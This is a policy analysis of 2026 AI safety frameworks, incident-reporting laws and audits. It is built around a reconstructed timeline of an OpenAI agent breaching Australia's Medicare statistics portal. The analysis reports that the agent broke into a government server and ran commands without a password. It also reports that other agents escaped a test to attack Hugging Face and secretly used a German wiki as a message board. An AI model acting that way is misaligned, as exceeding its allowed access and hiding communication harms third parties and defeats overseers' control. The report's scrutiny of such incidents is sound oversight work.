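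Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.4 is built around Risk Reports, which the company writes about its own models and which outside reviewers may examine. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review and approve the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log. The Trust can therefore get a second opinion without management's consent. It cannot use this power to block a release, but a board that ignored the opinion would have to answer to the Trust, which elects most of its members. Staff can report violations of the policy through the anonymous channel that Anthropic described in 2025.

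Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic's rewrite broke promises people had relied on for important decisions. He reads the exact wording less closely than usual because the new policy is designed to be flexible. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

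### Harms that fall outside

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It focuses on severe harm, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

Hardly any of the findings in the earlier cases would qualify. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people. A chatbot that flatters users in crisis, or flirts with fourteen-year-olds, could hurt many people without causing a single incident large enough to qualify. The invented chatbot that helps a girl hide an eating disorder would fall far below the threshold. A company can still write rules and block launches over such harms, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but these frameworks do not say who must decide.

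Company frameworks partly cover political manipulation. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The newer document includes it but sets no danger levels for it, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will usually work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which may show up only as a pattern across many accounts. But it means the ordinary trust-and-safety teams must again handle the problem, with all the handoffs between them.

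### Who must be told, and how soon

| Rule | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents to the state | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
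| Illinois's SB 315 | Have an independent auditor check the company | Every year, from 2028 |
| White House accord | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026, voluntary |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to specify who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently. The chapter gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI's framework makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the EU code and OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for California's law. Regulators can use this to identify which company to pursue, but employees with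 a worrying finding also need to know which person to tell.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A company must publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies report critical safety incidents to the state, not the public. Such an incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, though Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model can also count if it happens outside a test.

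The law also protects whistleblowers. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advises that companies may have to change their employment agreements and internal reporting channels to comply. The main protections cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so they would probably do little for a reviewer who thought a chatbot was too lenient about eating disorders.

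New York's law will also require published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits, but the state's later law, SB 53, does not require them.

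OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord had no dates until December, when Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies must hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline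 for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

### Ninety-two days from breach to prime minister

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

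| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the e-mail in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
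| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have been told |

The government made the breach public on 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or passwords. In November, Information Age reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the incident (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

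OpenAI's computers held a record of the breach from 19 June, but no public evidence shows that any employee noticed it before the review. If none had, the breach went undiscovered for up to 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before writing to Australia, and the prime minister's office was told nine days after the message reached the agency's inbox.

The 29-day delay in telling the agency is the hardest to defend. OpenAI's agent had found a way to run commands on a government server without a password, and other hackers could have found it too while the people who could repair the flaw didn't know about it. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what its agent had done, since a muddled report would have wasted the agency's time.

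OpenAI made matters worse in Australia by writing to an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody read the e-mail until the next day. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it had promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police.

### Which rules would have applied

Probably none of the rules required OpenAI to report this breach. If they had, a 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on 15 August, and a 15-day deadline on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its e-mail.

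In July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test. An official from California's emergency office told lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The Medicare breach injured nobody and did far less damage, so it would be very unlikely to meet the threshold either. New York's shorter deadline would help only if the state interprets "critical safety incident" more broadly than California does.

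The EU code most plausibly covers the breach, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches. But the agent was internal, the server was in Australia and the harm was small, so OpenAI could argue that the event was not serious enough or fell outside the EU's reach. In May, other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks. The website was inside the EU, but the code's deadlines did not cover that kind of event, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

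Illinois's audits and the White House accord set no deadline for reporting an incident. A good auditor might have asked, but only afterwards, why a known breach stayed with OpenAI's security team for a month.

If all these rules had applied, OpenAI would have reported to officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, but none of the rules sets a deadline for telling the victim. Under OpenAI's own framework, which comes closest, staff are to consider whether outreach beyond the legal requirements is "advisable", so the company decides the timing. Australia plans its own AI safety law for 2027.

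In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed. It suggested requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, Sizov (2026) reports in InternetUA. Such monitoring might have shortened the 54 days in which nobody noticed the breach, but it would not have shortened the next 29, when OpenAI already knew.

### Do the rules change decisions?

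The Medicare case shows why a deadline for telling outsiders can help. Without one, each further check seems reasonable, and weeks can pass. A deadline also gives a junior employee a reason to press a senior one without having to win an argument about how serious the danger is. Naming the decision-maker would have helped Meta's safety staff, who could not check whether Zuckerberg had really rejected parental controls.

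Critics could reply that a company can satisfy most of these rules by producing documents. Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", said Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). A company that has trouble meeting its framework can then loosen it, and one that writes a vague framework has less to breach.

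Johnston's group, the Midas Project, accuses OpenAI of breaking its own rules. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes up to three risk tiers, or levels of danger, for each kind of risk. The Midas Project found that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and alleges at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies and points to the assessments it publishes under its Preparedness Framework. Those assessments did not cover loss of control, the risk shown by the recent escape of OpenAI's agents.

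The accusation is plausible but not clear-cut. OpenAI's framework provides for tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It also commits OpenAI to documenting the results of its risk assessments and publishing details at launch. A court could decide that this requires OpenAI to report something on loss of control, though perhaps not a numbered tier. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than an hour of OpenAI's revenue if that is about $50 billion a year.

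Outsiders can't check whether companies meet the reporting duty, because the reports are not public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Mission Local). On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleging that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products were (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). These are allegations, but unlike a published framework, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages.

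The frameworks do have some effect, contrary to the strongest form of the paperwork objection. OpenAI accepted a large computing bill for monitoring Astra, and its rating of the model gave outsiders a specific claim to hold it to. There is much less evidence that a framework has made a company give up a release it wanted.

A badly designed reporting deadline could do harm. If the deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, a company that never looks has nothing to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched billions of old runs, and a less careful competitor might still not know about a similar one. Deadlines therefore need an accompanying duty to look for incidents. Very short deadlines may also produce hasty reports that officials can't use, like Meta's unreviewed tips about child abuse.

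Audits could supply some of the missing evidence if auditors can ask about decisions as well as models. In August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. They could describe what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's managers knew or when they knew it.

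In November, OpenAI began a pilot in which METR and three other organisations assess its safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing the results. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire by 31 December will need the same kind of access. To test whether a framework works, they would have to trace real findings, including some that never reached a senior committee, and establish who received each one, how long that person took to act and who made any decision not to act.
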